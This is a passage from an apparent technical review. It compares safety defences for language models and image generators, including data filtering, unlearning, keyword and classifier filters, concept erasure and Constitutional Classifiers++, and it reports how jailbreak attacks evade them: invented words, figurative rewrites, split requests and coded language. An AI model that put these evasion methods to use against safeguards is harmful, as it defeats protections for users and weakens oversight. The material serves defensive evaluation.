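A developer could avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by filtering dangerous information out of the texts used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Li and colleagues had doubted that filtering would be enough, because an attacker with access to fine-tuning could put the information back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much fine-tuning this would take.

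Their filter combines a keyword list with a meaning-based classifier, but checks training documents instead of prompts:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 papers related to biological threats.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms. It keeps documents with fewer than two of them, which make up more than 90 percent of the collection.
3. A small classifier judges the remaining documents by their meaning, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold.

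A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the keyword list flags. In the final part of the training data, this removed 9.36 percent of documents. The version with the classifier removed 4.96 percent, because the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted biology without measurably reducing their unrelated abilities. The filtered models were still resistant to learning the material after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after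 training, which included circuit breakers.

Filtering has practical drawbacks, however. A company that already has a trained model can apply RMU to it in a short training run, but would have to repeat pretraining to benefit from a filter. The company also has to decide in advance what the model shouldn't know, so a later complaint about another character would require a new model or another defence. O'Brien and colleagues used fairly small models and trained them only until the unfiltered one reached about 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions. Their experiments don't show whether a much more capable model could work out missing facts from the science it still knows.

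### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use information it was never trained on if a user supplies it. Suppose the Pondo company has removed every trace of Pondo from its chatbot. A user can paste in a page about the otter's name, raincoat and habits, then ask for a story. To write it, the chatbot needs only the ability to read the page and write stories, which the company wants to keep.

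O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in their filtered models, which could use dangerous biological information once it was in the prompt. The user doesn't have to know the information beforehand if the model has a search tool that can find it. Circuit breakers gave some protection against this, but none of the defences the team tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

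How well unlearning prevents misuse depends on what the user lacks. If the main obstacle is finding a rare fact, a model with neither that fact nor a search tool offers little help. If the user has the documents but can't understand or apply them, the model's general skills may be enough to help. Unlearning can't remove those skills without making the model worse at ordinary science and programming. An operator can filter what users paste in and what search tools return, but filters miss some dangerous text and flag some harmless text.

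### Different targets and attackers

The ripple effect and the recovery of forgotten knowledge are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model would produce a harmful answer. Yuan and colleagues, like Peleg and colleagues, tested whether a model still retained facts such as who wrote a book. A model can become extremely unlikely to write instructions for a crime while retaining most of the facts those instructions would contain.

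The attackers also had different levels of access. Someone who uses a public chatbot can change only the prompt, while someone who downloads a model can inspect its activations, retrain it or undo part of an edit. Unlearning harmful answers may be useful for a public service even if the facts remain in the weights. Those remaining facts are a more serious weakness in a model that anyone can download, and there the evidence is better for filtering the pretraining data than for unlearning.

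Some conflicts remain. Some of the jailbreaks Łucki and colleagues tested had seemed ineffective in earlier work, so a low attack success rate may partly reflect a weak attempt. The ripple-effect tests included attacks that adjust their prompts to the model, but they didn't establish how much a determined attacker could do.

Recovery tests can overstate how much knowledge remains after unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, point out that some of these tests add substantial new information to the model. If researchers retrain a model on biology papers and it then answers biology questions, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the material again. A fairer test would give the same retraining to a model that had never seen the material and compare how quickly the two improve. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered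 models could serve as that comparison for the biology left out of their training data.

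## Which defence does best when all face the same prompts?

The ranking depends on how the attacker disguises the prompt. In a broad comparison on an image generator, a keyword list beat a trained classifier on undisguised prompts but did far worse on one kind of invented-word prompt. Figurative prompts often got past both. Each of the main comparisons leaves out at least one of the four defences, so a full ranking has to combine results from different tests.

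### Plain requests to an image generator

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, including explicit pornography, drug crimes and company logos. The researchers began with 12,251 prompts. Most of the sexual, violent and disturbing ones came from older collections. For cartoon characters, a language model was given pictures of 143 Disney characters and 60 Pokémon and wrote five prompts for each. Language models then rewrote all the prompts to make them clearer and more uniform. Finally, the researchers removed near-duplicates and any prompt that failed to produce the intended content on two newer generators.

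Each defence is scored by its risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one of two pictures is risky. Because each prompt gets two tries, a prompt that produces a risky picture half the time counts towards the ratio 75 percent of the time. A model that can read pictures judges them, using a note for each prompt on what would make the picture risky, such as the presence of a particular character. Its accuracy averaged 91.8 percent with these notes and 71.0 percent with only a definition of the category.

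The table shows risk ratios for Stable Diffusion v1.4 with no filter, with a keyword list and with a text classifier.

| Category | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 22.2% | 11.0% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% |
| Drug crimes | 74.1% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% |
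| Cartoon characters | 82.6% | 3.0% | 58.8% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% |
| Average of all 14 categories | 79.0% | 11.9% | 24.7% |

The classifier's published average is 17.0 percent, but its figures for the 14 categories average 24.7 percent. The other filters' published averages match their category figures. The 17.0 is probably a copying error, because it is also the classifier's result for political metaphors, the last category in the list. The keyword list does better than the classifier on either average.

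Much of the list's lead comes from copyright prompts. Without those for logos and cartoon characters, the averages would be 13.4 percent for the list and 18.7 percent for the classifier. Jin and colleagues found a similar weakness in what appears to be the same classifier, which caught only 45.0 percent of their copyright prompts.

The researchers also tested two filters that check the finished picture. These left average risk ratios of 66.2 and 51.0 percent, and the researchers conclude that risk is easier to identify in prompts than in pictures. But their own judge reliably recognised risky pictures once it was told what to look for, so the filters' narrow training is a likelier explanation for the high ratios. One filter stopped most explicit pornography but hardly any pictures of political figures.

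### Why two tests of keyword filters disagree

In Jin and colleagues' test, a keyword filter caught only 15.6 percent of harmful prompts. To compare this with the risk ratios, suppose that a filter is equally likely to stop prompts that would have produced a risky picture and prompts that wouldn't. Its recall is then

1 − (risk ratio with the filter / risk ratio without it).

By this estimate, the keyword list in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* had a recall of 85 percent and the classifier 69 percent. The corresponding figures from Jin and colleagues, without attack prompts, are about 17 percent for keywords and 77 percent for the classifier. The classifier did about equally well in both tests, so the difference between the keyword filters' results probably comes from the lists and how closely the prompts matched them.

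*T2I-RiskyPrompt* drew its keyword list from the test prompts. GPT-4o extracted keywords from every prompt, and for most categories the list keeps about 20 of the most frequent. For political figures, logos and cartoon characters, it includes every name that appeared in the prompts. The test therefore shows how well the list catches the prompts it was made from, which is much easier than catching new ones.

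The rewriting also favoured the keyword list. The language model had instructions to emphasise each prompt's category and avoid symbolic descriptions, so the rewritten prompts tend to use the same explicit words. A single keyword could identify about 90 percent of the prompts in the blood and drugs categories. The rewritten prompts had an average perplexity of 86, compared with 1,891 to 3,143 in five older collections, so their wording was much more predictable.

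Some of the listed words, including "bag", "money", "store", "dark", "Alice" and "Anna", would also block many harmless requests. A parent's request for a picture of a girl called Anna with a shopping bag would match the list twice. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* has no harmless prompts, so its results can't show how often this would happen. The low false positive rate that Jin and colleagues measured was for a different list.

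It is also uncertain exactly how well the list worked. In a separate check, it detected 92.9 percent of the prompts on average, so at most 7.1 percent could have produced a risky picture, yet the reported risk ratio is 11.9 percent. The discrepancy is largest for political figures, where the list reportedly detected 99.8 percent of prompts but the risk ratio was still 17.8 percent.

For most kinds of harm, Jin and colleagues' result is a better guide to what an operator can expect, because users don't choose their words from the operator's list. Names are the exception: if the Pondo company lists its otter's name, a plain request for the character has to include a listed word. The cartoon prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also include listed names, since the list detected all of them, so the company can't use the 3.0 percent risk ratio to judge how the list would handle a user who describes an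 otter in a yellow raincoat instead of naming it.

### Concept erasure on the same prompts

The researchers also tested nine defences that act inside Stable Diffusion v1.4:

- Negative prompts, SLD and Safree steer each picture away from a list of unwanted words while it is forming. They leave the weights unchanged.
- UCE, RECE and SPEED calculate an edit to the weights.
- SafetyDPO, MACE and TRCE retrain the model.

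In the first comparison, each defence had to suppress four kinds of content at once. The FID here compares the defended model's pictures with the original model's for the same 3,000 harmless prompts, not with real photographs, so it measures how much a defence changes ordinary pictures.

| Defence | Sexual | Violent | Disturbing | Illegal | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | – |
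| Negative prompt | 85.9% | 24.5% | 48.6% | 39.4% | 15.8 |
| SLD | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 14.9 |
| Safree | 87.9% | 23.2% | 47.0% | 34.1% | 17.6 |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 16.6 |
| RECE | 39.9% | 20.0% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 23.1 |
| SPEED | 67.0% | 36.4% | 79.9% | 51.1% | 21.8 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 15.8 |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 36.5 |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 12.1 |

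MACE had the lowest risk ratio for three of the four kinds of content, but it changed harmless pictures the most. Its pictures also matched their prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 25.1, against 31.0 for the original model and 30.5 for TRCE. TRCE had the lowest risk ratio for the fourth kind, sexual content, and the lowest FID. The researchers suggest that TRCE's method suits sexual pictures because they look fairly similar to one another, while pictures of illegal activities vary widely.

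UCE did poorly partly because the task was hard. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' test, UCE left nudity in about a third of the pictures when nudity was the only target. In this comparison, it had to suppress four kinds of content with one edit, and a prompt counted as a failure if either of two pictures was risky.

The researchers made separate versions of the defences for cartoon characters and political figures. The table below also includes the two text filters, which have no FID because they don't change the pictures they let through. A dash in both columns of a pair means training collapsed and left the model unusable.

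| Defence | Cartoon characters | FID | Political figures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | – | 91.4% | – |
| Keyword list | 3.0% | – | 17.8% | – |
| Text classifier | 58.8% | – | 30.7% | – |
| Negative prompt | 56.7% | 14.5 | 66.2% | 14.4 |
| SLD | 64.6% | 13.1 | 64.4% | 14.7 |
| Safree | 54.5% | 15.2 | 67.1% | 15.5 |
| UCE | 54.5% | 50.2 | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| RECE | – | – | – | – |
| SPEED | 85.4% | 18.1 | 20.1% | 11.2 |
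| SafetyDPO | – | – | – | – |
| MACE | 28.1% | 41.9 | 0.5% | 31.1 |
| TRCE | 15.7% | 22.5 | 5.9% | 11.1 |

No defence did best in every category. The keyword list was strongest against named cartoon characters, but MACE and TRCE did better than it against political figures. For explicit pornography, the classifier, the keyword list and TRCE left similar risk ratios of 1.3, 2.1 and 3.2 percent respectively.

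The comparison gives the keyword list an advantage for cartoon characters, because the list contained all 198 character names from the prompts, while the internal defences used 50 words for copyright. With more names, the erasure methods might have suppressed more characters, though editing more concepts could also have damaged other pictures more. UCE already changed harmless pictures heavily and still left a risk ratio of 54.5 percent.

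The researchers think all nine defences are of limited use against copyright infringement, because characters differ and each appears in many forms. That judgement is rather harsh on TRCE, which cut the risk ratio by about four-fifths. The Pondo company also has an easier task than the test set, since it needs to remove only one otter.

### The same prompts in disguise

For the attack tests, the researchers chose 50 prompts at random from each category, 700 in all, and disguised them with five attacks. MMA and SneakyPrompt produce invented words. The other three use language models. PGJ replaces words with the names of things that look similar, DACA describes the parts of a scene separately, and MJA rewrites the request figuratively. The table shows the average risk ratio for Stable Diffusion v1.4 behind each filter.

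| Attack | Keyword list | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 19% |
| MMA | 64% | 23% |
| SneakyPrompt | 17% | 40% |
| DACA | 10% | 27% |
| PGJ | 22% | 27% |
| MJA | 41% | 52% |

MMA raised the risk ratio by 62 percentage points when the keyword list was the defence, but by only 4 points when the classifier was. The classifier also did much better than the keyword list against Jin and colleagues' attack prompts, which also came from MMA.

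SneakyPrompt also uses invented words, but in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* it did better against the classifier than against the list, so the results don't support the broader claim that classifiers stop invented words. One likely reason is that SneakyPrompt searches by trial and error. The attacker in this test learned whether the filter had blocked each attempt, so the search could keep changing the invented words until the prompt passed the classifier. SneakyPrompt may have done worse against the list because it replaces only some words, and the rewritten test prompts often contain several listed ones.

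MJA, which uses figurative prompts, was the most successful attack against the classifier, raising its risk ratio from 19 to 52 percent. It also did well against the keyword list. Figurative prompts don't contain the gibberish that makes invented words conspicuous. The other two attacks that use language models each raised the classifier's risk ratio by only 8 points.

The classifier would therefore be the better filter against MMA, and the keyword list against the other four attacks. But this list contains every name and many of the most common words from the original prompts. A general-purpose list would probably let many more of the disguised prompts through, as such a list did with undisguised prompts in Jin and colleagues' test.

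The researchers did not run these attacks on the nine internal defences, so it is unknown whether MACE or TRCE would have stopped the prompts that got past the filters. Jin and colleagues also leave unlearning for future work. Earlier tests of erasure under attack used other prompts, and their results ranged from near-complete protection to almost none.

### When bypassing the filter is not enough

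A filter can look weak or strong on the same prompts depending on the measure. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check the prompts and a small classifier to check the pictures for each of seven image generators. They then ran 400 prompts per attack through each system. The table gives the range of results across the seven generators.

| Attack | Bypass rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
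| DACA | 54.0–58.5% | 4.75–8.25% |
| PGJ | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6.0% |
| SneakyPrompt | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% |
| MMA | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.5–0.75% | 0.5–0.75% |

DACA's bypass rate was about seven times SneakyPrompt's. But SneakyPrompt had the higher attack success rate on five of the seven generators and tied with DACA on another. Jin and colleagues had people check the pictures that the automatic judge flagged as harmful. This lowered the success rates by at most half a percentage point, so the judge's false alarms don't explain why the ranking reversed.

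More likely, DACA and PGJ often remove the harmful content along with the suspicious words. Only about 9 to 14 percent of the DACA prompts that got through produced a harmful picture. Most of the others had become harmless, so it is hard to call letting them through a failure. Comparing defences by bypass rate would count these prompts against the checks and could favour a filter that blocks more harmless prompts.

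The attack success rate has a different weakness, because it also depends on what the generator can draw. PGJ's bypass rate varied by no more than 2.5 percentage points across the seven generators, but its success rate was more than three times as high on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as on HunyuanDiT. Upgrading the generator may therefore change the risk even if the filters stay the same. Without any defence, the eight generators tested in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* had average risk ratios from 77.4 to 92.3 percent, and the more capable models tended to score higher. Stable Diffusion 3 scored highest, but it had an advantage because it was one of the two models used to select the prompts.

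### Nine defences for language models

Hong and colleagues ran a similar comparison of nine defences on eleven language models, using 20 attacks and 100 harmful requests. Five of the models were small and open, with up to about 8 billion parameters, and six were commercial or hosted, such as GPT-5.2. Half of the requests were ones that undefended models often answered, and the rest were ones they usually refused. The defences included a keyword-type filter and one that judges intent, but not adversarial training or unlearning.

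The table shows averages for the five open models. Without a defence, the attack success rate was about 38 percent. The multiple-choice column measures accuracy on questions about general knowledge and common misconceptions, and the last column measures how many of the instructions in a harmless prompt the model followed. Both columns show the change in percentage points.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Multiple-choice accuracy | Instructions followed |
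|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Checks the answer for listed phrases | 2.5% | −34.0 | −56.7 |
| PrimeGuard | Judges the request's intent and risk | 6.9% | −4.0 | −11.7 |
| Input filter | Removes listed words from the prompt | 7.4% | −55.2 | −73.1 |
| Back-translation | Reconstructs the prompt from an answer | 10.3% | −58.7 | −47.6 |
| JailGuard | Compares answers to altered prompts | 17.5% | −11.0 | −21.0 |
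| SmoothLLM | Makes random changes to the prompt | 30.5% | +1.4 | −13.0 |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable answers | 34.9% | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| GradSafe | Checks the model's gradients | 36.8% | −3.0 | +0.7 |
| RPO | Adds optimised safety text | 41.2% | −1.8 | −2.0 |

The input filter and PrimeGuard reduced attack success by almost the same amount, but the input filter did far more damage to ordinary answers. PrimeGuard was slower, taking 23.7 seconds per run compared with 5.6 for the input filter. Hong and colleagues tested PrimeGuard only on the open models because their version needs access to the model's internal computations. On the six hosted models, the input filter cut attack success from 26.6 to 9.9 percent but also lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 69.0 points.

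The input filter did too much damage to be typical of keyword filters. Hong and colleagues describe it as deliberately conservative, and it combines a list of words with a check for refusal phrases. It hardly changed how often the open models refused multiple-choice questions, so most of the lost accuracy came from wrong or unusable answers. Jin and colleagues' keyword filter, by comparison, flagged only 1.55 percent of harmless image prompts. The result shows that a badly designed filter can severely reduce a model's accuracy, but it provides little evidence about how much damage a short list of forbidden names would do.

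A defence's measured effect on harmless prompts also depends on the test used. SmoothLLM slightly raised the open models' multiple-choice accuracy, but they followed far fewer instructions, a decline that a company testing only multiple-choice questions would have missed. SmoothLLM's random changes to a prompt may leave a model able to pick the right option from four but make it miss a detail in a longer request.

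The choice of judge can change whether a defence seems to work. RPO increased attack success by 3.2 percentage points when scored by the main judge, a GPT-4.1-mini model given only the answer. It reduced attack success by 0.8 points when scored by HarmBench's judge, too little to distinguish from no effect, and by 2.0 points when scored by a simple check for refusal phrases. In another test, Hong and colleagues gave HarmBench's judge the same saved answers with either the original request or the disguised prompt, and the measured success rates differed by 71 to 87 points.

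Hong and colleagues point out that a model may fail to carry out a disguised request, and this applies to Ministral-8B, one of the open models. It gave harmful answers to 55.2 percent of the plain requests, but to only 24.8 percent on average once the attacks had disguised them. For a weak model like this, a defence that stops plain requests may prevent more harm than one designed for sophisticated attacks.

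### How much the attacker knows

All these results depend on what the attacker knows about the defence. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, distinguish three levels:

- A defence-unaware attacker prepares prompts for the unprotected model.
- A defence-aware attacker knows that there is a defence but not its exact rules.
- A rule-aware attacker knows the rules and can design prompts against them. This is the adaptive attacker in its strongest form.

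In the running example, a defence-unaware user prepares a prompt on a private copy of the image generator and then submits it to the Pondo company's service. A defence-aware user suspects that the service has a keyword list and tries different spellings. A rule-aware user has a copy of the list and can check a prompt against it before submitting it. If the company publishes an erased generator, anyone who downloads it can study and attack the defence directly.

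Reš and colleagues propose AlcaTRAz, a defence that inserts punctuation marks at chosen places in the prompt. They reason that jailbreak prompts are more fragile than ordinary ones, so small changes may break the attack while preserving the user's meaning. They used a program to evolve the insertion rule over 105 generations, keeping versions that made a model less likely to comply with jailbreaks, and then tested the result on 33 open models with 22 kinds of attack.

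In 73.4 percent of the model and attack combinations, AlcaTRAz had a better combined score for security and usefulness than any of the three other defences tested that work on prompts or exchanges. The average quality of answers to short harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35 on a scale from 0 to 10. But Reš and colleagues used fixed attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence. They make no claim about attackers who know the rule and could test their prompts with the punctuation already inserted, and they recommend AlcaTRAz only as one layer among several.

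The attacks in the other comparisons fall between these levels. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, attackers didn't know the filter's rules but could tell when it blocked a prompt. Hong and colleagues ran each attack against the model and its defence together, so attacks that search by trial and error could adjust to the defence. But many of the 20 attacks rewrite the request in a fixed way, regardless of the result.

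An average across attacks can hide a serious weakness. GPT-5.2 without added defences gave harmful answers 4.7 percent of the time across 16 attacks, but 41.8 percent of the time against GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly revises its prompts based on the results. Attackers can choose the method that works best, so the highest rate is often more informative than the average.

The adaptive tests described earlier had mixed results. The developers of GuardT2I and SafeGuider had limited success in attacking their own detectors, while Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the abilities that other researchers' unlearning methods had supposedly removed. A low success rate is therefore more convincing when independent researchers who knew how the defence worked have tried to break it.

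### Five classes of prompt and four defences

The table below combines these comparisons with the earlier tests of each defence. "Measured" means a published test covers this kind of prompt and defence, and "expected" means the entry is inferred from how the defence works. The adversarial training entries cover only language models, because the image-generator studies combine it with erasure. The unlearning results come from both kinds of model.

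| Prompt class | Keyword filter | Meaning-based filter | Adversarial training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Strong if the list contains the user's words, weak otherwise (measured) | Fairly strong, but often weak on copyright (measured) | Strong (measured) | Ranges from weak to strong by method and concept (measured) |
| Altered spelling or other language | Weak unless the filter normalises spelling and covers the language (expected) | Can be weak against look-alike letters without special training (measured) | Strong against translation in one test (measured) | Fairly strong if the edit removes the output itself (expected) |
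| Invented words | Weak against MMA, stronger against SneakyPrompt (measured) | Strong against MMA, weaker when the attacker can search against the filter (measured) | Usually strong against searched strings (measured) | Ranges from weak to strong by method (measured) |
| Indirect or figurative description | Weak against synonyms and figurative prompts (measured) | Weak against figurative prompts (measured) | Strong against paraphrases only if training included them (measured) | Mixed, and better when training includes indirect examples (measured) |
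| Split request | Weak (expected) | Weak if the filter checks each part separately (expected) | Weak if training used only single messages (expected) | Weak if the parts are harmless and the user can combine them (expected) |

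## How much does it help to combine the defences?

Combining defences helps, but often much less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If one filter misses 10 percent of harmful prompts and another misses 20 percent, the two together miss 2 percent only if the second also misses 20 percent of the prompts that got past the first. In a test of four filters around one image generator, the filters seem to have missed many of the same prompts.

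### Four filters on the same prompts

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* combined the keyword list and text classifier described earlier with two filters that check the finished picture. Stable Diffusion v1.4 had an average risk ratio of 79.0 percent with no filter, 11.9 percent with the keyword list alone and 8.9 percent with all four filters. Adding the other three filters to the keyword list therefore lowered the risk ratio by only about a quarter.

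To find what independent misses would leave, divide each filter's risk ratio by 79.0 percent, which gives the share of the risk that it lets through, and multiply the results:

79.0% × (11.9/79.0) × (17.0/79.0) × (66.2/79.0) × (51.0/79.0) ≈ 1.4%.

The calculation gives 2.0 percent if we use the text classifier's corrected average of 24.7 percent instead of the published 17.0 percent. The measured figure of 8.9 percent is more than four times as high.

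Multiplying averages can mislead when the categories differ as much as logos and gore do. Repeating the calculation within each category and then averaging gives 2.3 percent, so the mixture of categories explains little of the gap. The categories themselves vary widely:

| Category | Best single filter | All four filters | Expected with independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other illegal content | 27.9% | 11.3% | 8.6% |
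| Theft and robbery | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Cartoon characters | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Bloody content | 11.6% | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Political figures | 17.8% | 17.7% | 4.9% |
| Weapons and conflict | 11.0% | 18.1% | 1.2% |

For miscellaneous illegal content, the keyword list and the text classifier each left a risk ratio of 27.9 percent, but they evidently caught different prompts, and the combination came close to the result expected if the filters worked independently. For political figures, adding the other three filters to the keyword list made almost no difference.

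For weapons, the combination left 18.1 percent, although the text classifier alone left 11.0 percent. A system that blocks a request whenever any filter flags it can't do worse than its best filter, so either *T2I-RiskyPrompt* used some other rule or one of the figures is wrong. The paper doesn't specify how it combined the four verdicts. Replacing 18.1 with 11.0 would lower the overall average only to about 8.5 percent. But if a different rule applied throughout, blocking on any flag might have worked better than the published results suggest, and the evidence that the filters miss the same requests would be weaker.

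Two filters can miss the same prompts simply because some prompts are harder to catch than others. Suppose the Pondo company tests two filters on prompts, half of which name the otter and half of which only describe him. Each filter catches every prompt that names him and misses 40 percent of the descriptions, so each misses 20 percent overall. Even if the filters err independently on the descriptions, 16 percent of the descriptions, or 8 percent of all prompts, get past both. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give only 4 percent.

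Filters with similar designs can miss more of the same harmful content. Three of the four filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* use features from CLIP, a network that represents text and images as numbers that can be compared. If CLIP represents some harmful meaning poorly, all three may miss it.

### The same filters against disguised prompts

The combination did better than any single filter against all five attacks in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, but the size of the gain depended on the attack:

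| Attack | Best single filter | All four filters |
|---|---|---|
| MMA (invented words) | 23% | 5% |
| SneakyPrompt (invented words) | 17% | 9% |
| DACA (parts of a scene) | 10% | 3% |
| PGJ (look-alikes) | 22% | 5% |
| MJA (figurative language) | 41% | 25% |

If the keyword list and the text classifier missed prompts independently, multiplying their miss rates predicts that at least 6 percent of MMA prompts would get past both. Together the filters did as well as this predicts, because the text classifier caught most of the prompts that the keyword list missed.

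The filters shared a weakness against figurative prompts. For explicit pornography, each filter alone left a risk ratio between 54 and 82 percent under MJA. If the filters had missed prompts independently of each other, combining all four would have left between 14 and 26 percent, but the combination left 48 percent. The sample was only 50 prompts, and the attacker could see when the system blocked a request, so the attack may also have adapted to the combination. Either way, an operator who already has a text filter gains little against figurative prompts by adding more filters that also fail on them.

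### False alarms also accumulate

*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, with no harmless prompts, can't show what the four filters together would cost ordinary users. If a system blocks on any flag, its false positive rate is at least as high as that of its worst filter and at most the sum of all the rates. For two filters with independent errors, it is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the separate rates. At the rates of 1.55 and 14.6 percent that Jin and colleagues measured for a keyword filter and a small text classifier, the pair would flag between 14.6 and 16.2 percent, nearly all of it because of the classifier.

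*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba researchers of safeguards for image generators, measured how often separate and combined checks wrongly flag harmless requests. On the generator Z-Image-Turbo, a prompt check alone wrongly flagged 8.0 percent, a picture check alone 8.8 percent, and the two together 9.9 percent. If the errors had been independent, the combined figure would have been about 16 percent. The three figures use slightly different sets of harmless requests, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the two checks often flag the same requests. This overlap limits the added harm to ordinary users as well as the added protection.

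An operator who combines filters can keep the total false positive rate constant by making each filter more lenient, but each will then miss more harmful prompts. A fair test should therefore compare the combination with a single filter that refuses the same share of harmless requests.

### What an output check can recover

An output check examines the finished picture or written answer. If a user describes an otter in a yellow raincoat without naming Pondo, and the generator draws Pondo, a picture check can catch the request that a prompt filter missed, but only if it can recognise the character. The two picture filters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* weren't trained on cartoon characters, and they reduced the risk ratio for them only from 82.6 percent to 82.3 and 79.0 percent.

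An output check can't restore a harmless request that an earlier filter has blocked, and there may be many of these. Wang and colleagues report that their prompt classifiers flagged 35 to 47 percent of the requests whose pictures would have been safe without any safeguard. Many of the flagged prompts did ask for something forbidden, but the generator didn't draw it. Across five generators, prompts that named Elsa, the Disney character, produced a recognisable Elsa in only 22 to 67 percent of pictures. A company that relied on the output check would stop only the pictures that showed her, but it would first have to pay to generate all of them.

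*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the pair of filters that Sharma and colleagues had built for Anthropic, one to check the prompt and another to check the answer. Each filter lacked information it needed because it saw only the prompt or only the answer. The prompt filter could miss a request scattered in pieces through a long harmless text, and the answer filter could miss coded or figurative language that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt.

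These disguises also make the protected model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent, and another lowered it to 49 percent. Cunningham and colleagues still consider the weaknesses serious because the drop varied so much between disguises that attackers could probably find some that weaken the model less.

One solution is a single classifier that examines the whole exchange. It checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes. In tests with human attackers, it had about half as many serious failures per attempt as the two separate filters, but cost about 50 percent more to run.

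### A cheap check before an expensive one

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by running the more demanding classifier only when a lighter check flags something suspicious. The lighter check is a linear probe, which uses the activations that the protected model already computes as it writes. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harm score. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

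The full system works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange continuously and averages its scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.
3. The system combines the two scores as z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier, and refuses if z is too high.

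The probe can flag exchanges fairly readily because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. On real traffic, it sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged only 0.05 percent for refusal. But the classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe scores too low, because they never reach it. If the probe sends on a share a of harmful exchanges and the final score catches a share b of those, the system catches a × b of all harmful exchanges.

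The design provides good evidence that different kinds of check complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, two separate classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with a separate classifier's. Combining the probe with one classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1 percent of a collection of real conversations, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more. They chose the weights for the combined score using the same attacks they tested it on, which may slightly exaggerate the benefit, although equal weights worked almost as well.

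They also paid people to attack four versions of the system with eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Running cost is relative to that of the two separate filters.

| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Running cost | Real queries refused |
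|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The evidence for the lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. At the separate filters' failure rate, attackers would have found on average about 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, they would still have had about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The figures also don't show which of the last two systems protects better. No participant found a method that got either system to answer all eight questions in enough detail, but experts outside the paid programme did find such methods against the version with two classifiers, using automated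 tools and considerable effort.

### Adjusting a prompt instead of refusing it

Some filters can only pass or block a request, even when it is borderline. InGuard, a system proposed by Wang and colleagues, adds a third option. It works inside the image generator without changing the generator's weights.

First, a small classifier uses the text encoder's output to grade the prompt from 0 to 5 for sexual content and for gore, and to check whether it asks for one of five protected characters. InGuard blocks the prompts with the highest grades, passes the harmless ones unchanged and adjusts the rest. It never blocks a prompt at this stage just for naming a character. It would therefore adjust a request for Pondo on a skateboard, and the user might get a different animal on a skateboard.

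To adjust a prompt, InGuard replaces one token at a time and re-encodes the text to estimate how much each token contributes to the forbidden meaning. It then changes the token's encoding p to

(1 − γ)p + γp̂,

where p̂ is a version of the encoding without the forbidden meaning. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for tokens that seem to contribute more. "Pondo" should change a great deal and "skateboard" very little.

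The last part checks the picture about halfway through drawing. The five generators in the study use a method called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction v from noise to the finished picture. If x is the current noisy picture and t is the progress from 0 to 1, the system can estimate the finished picture as

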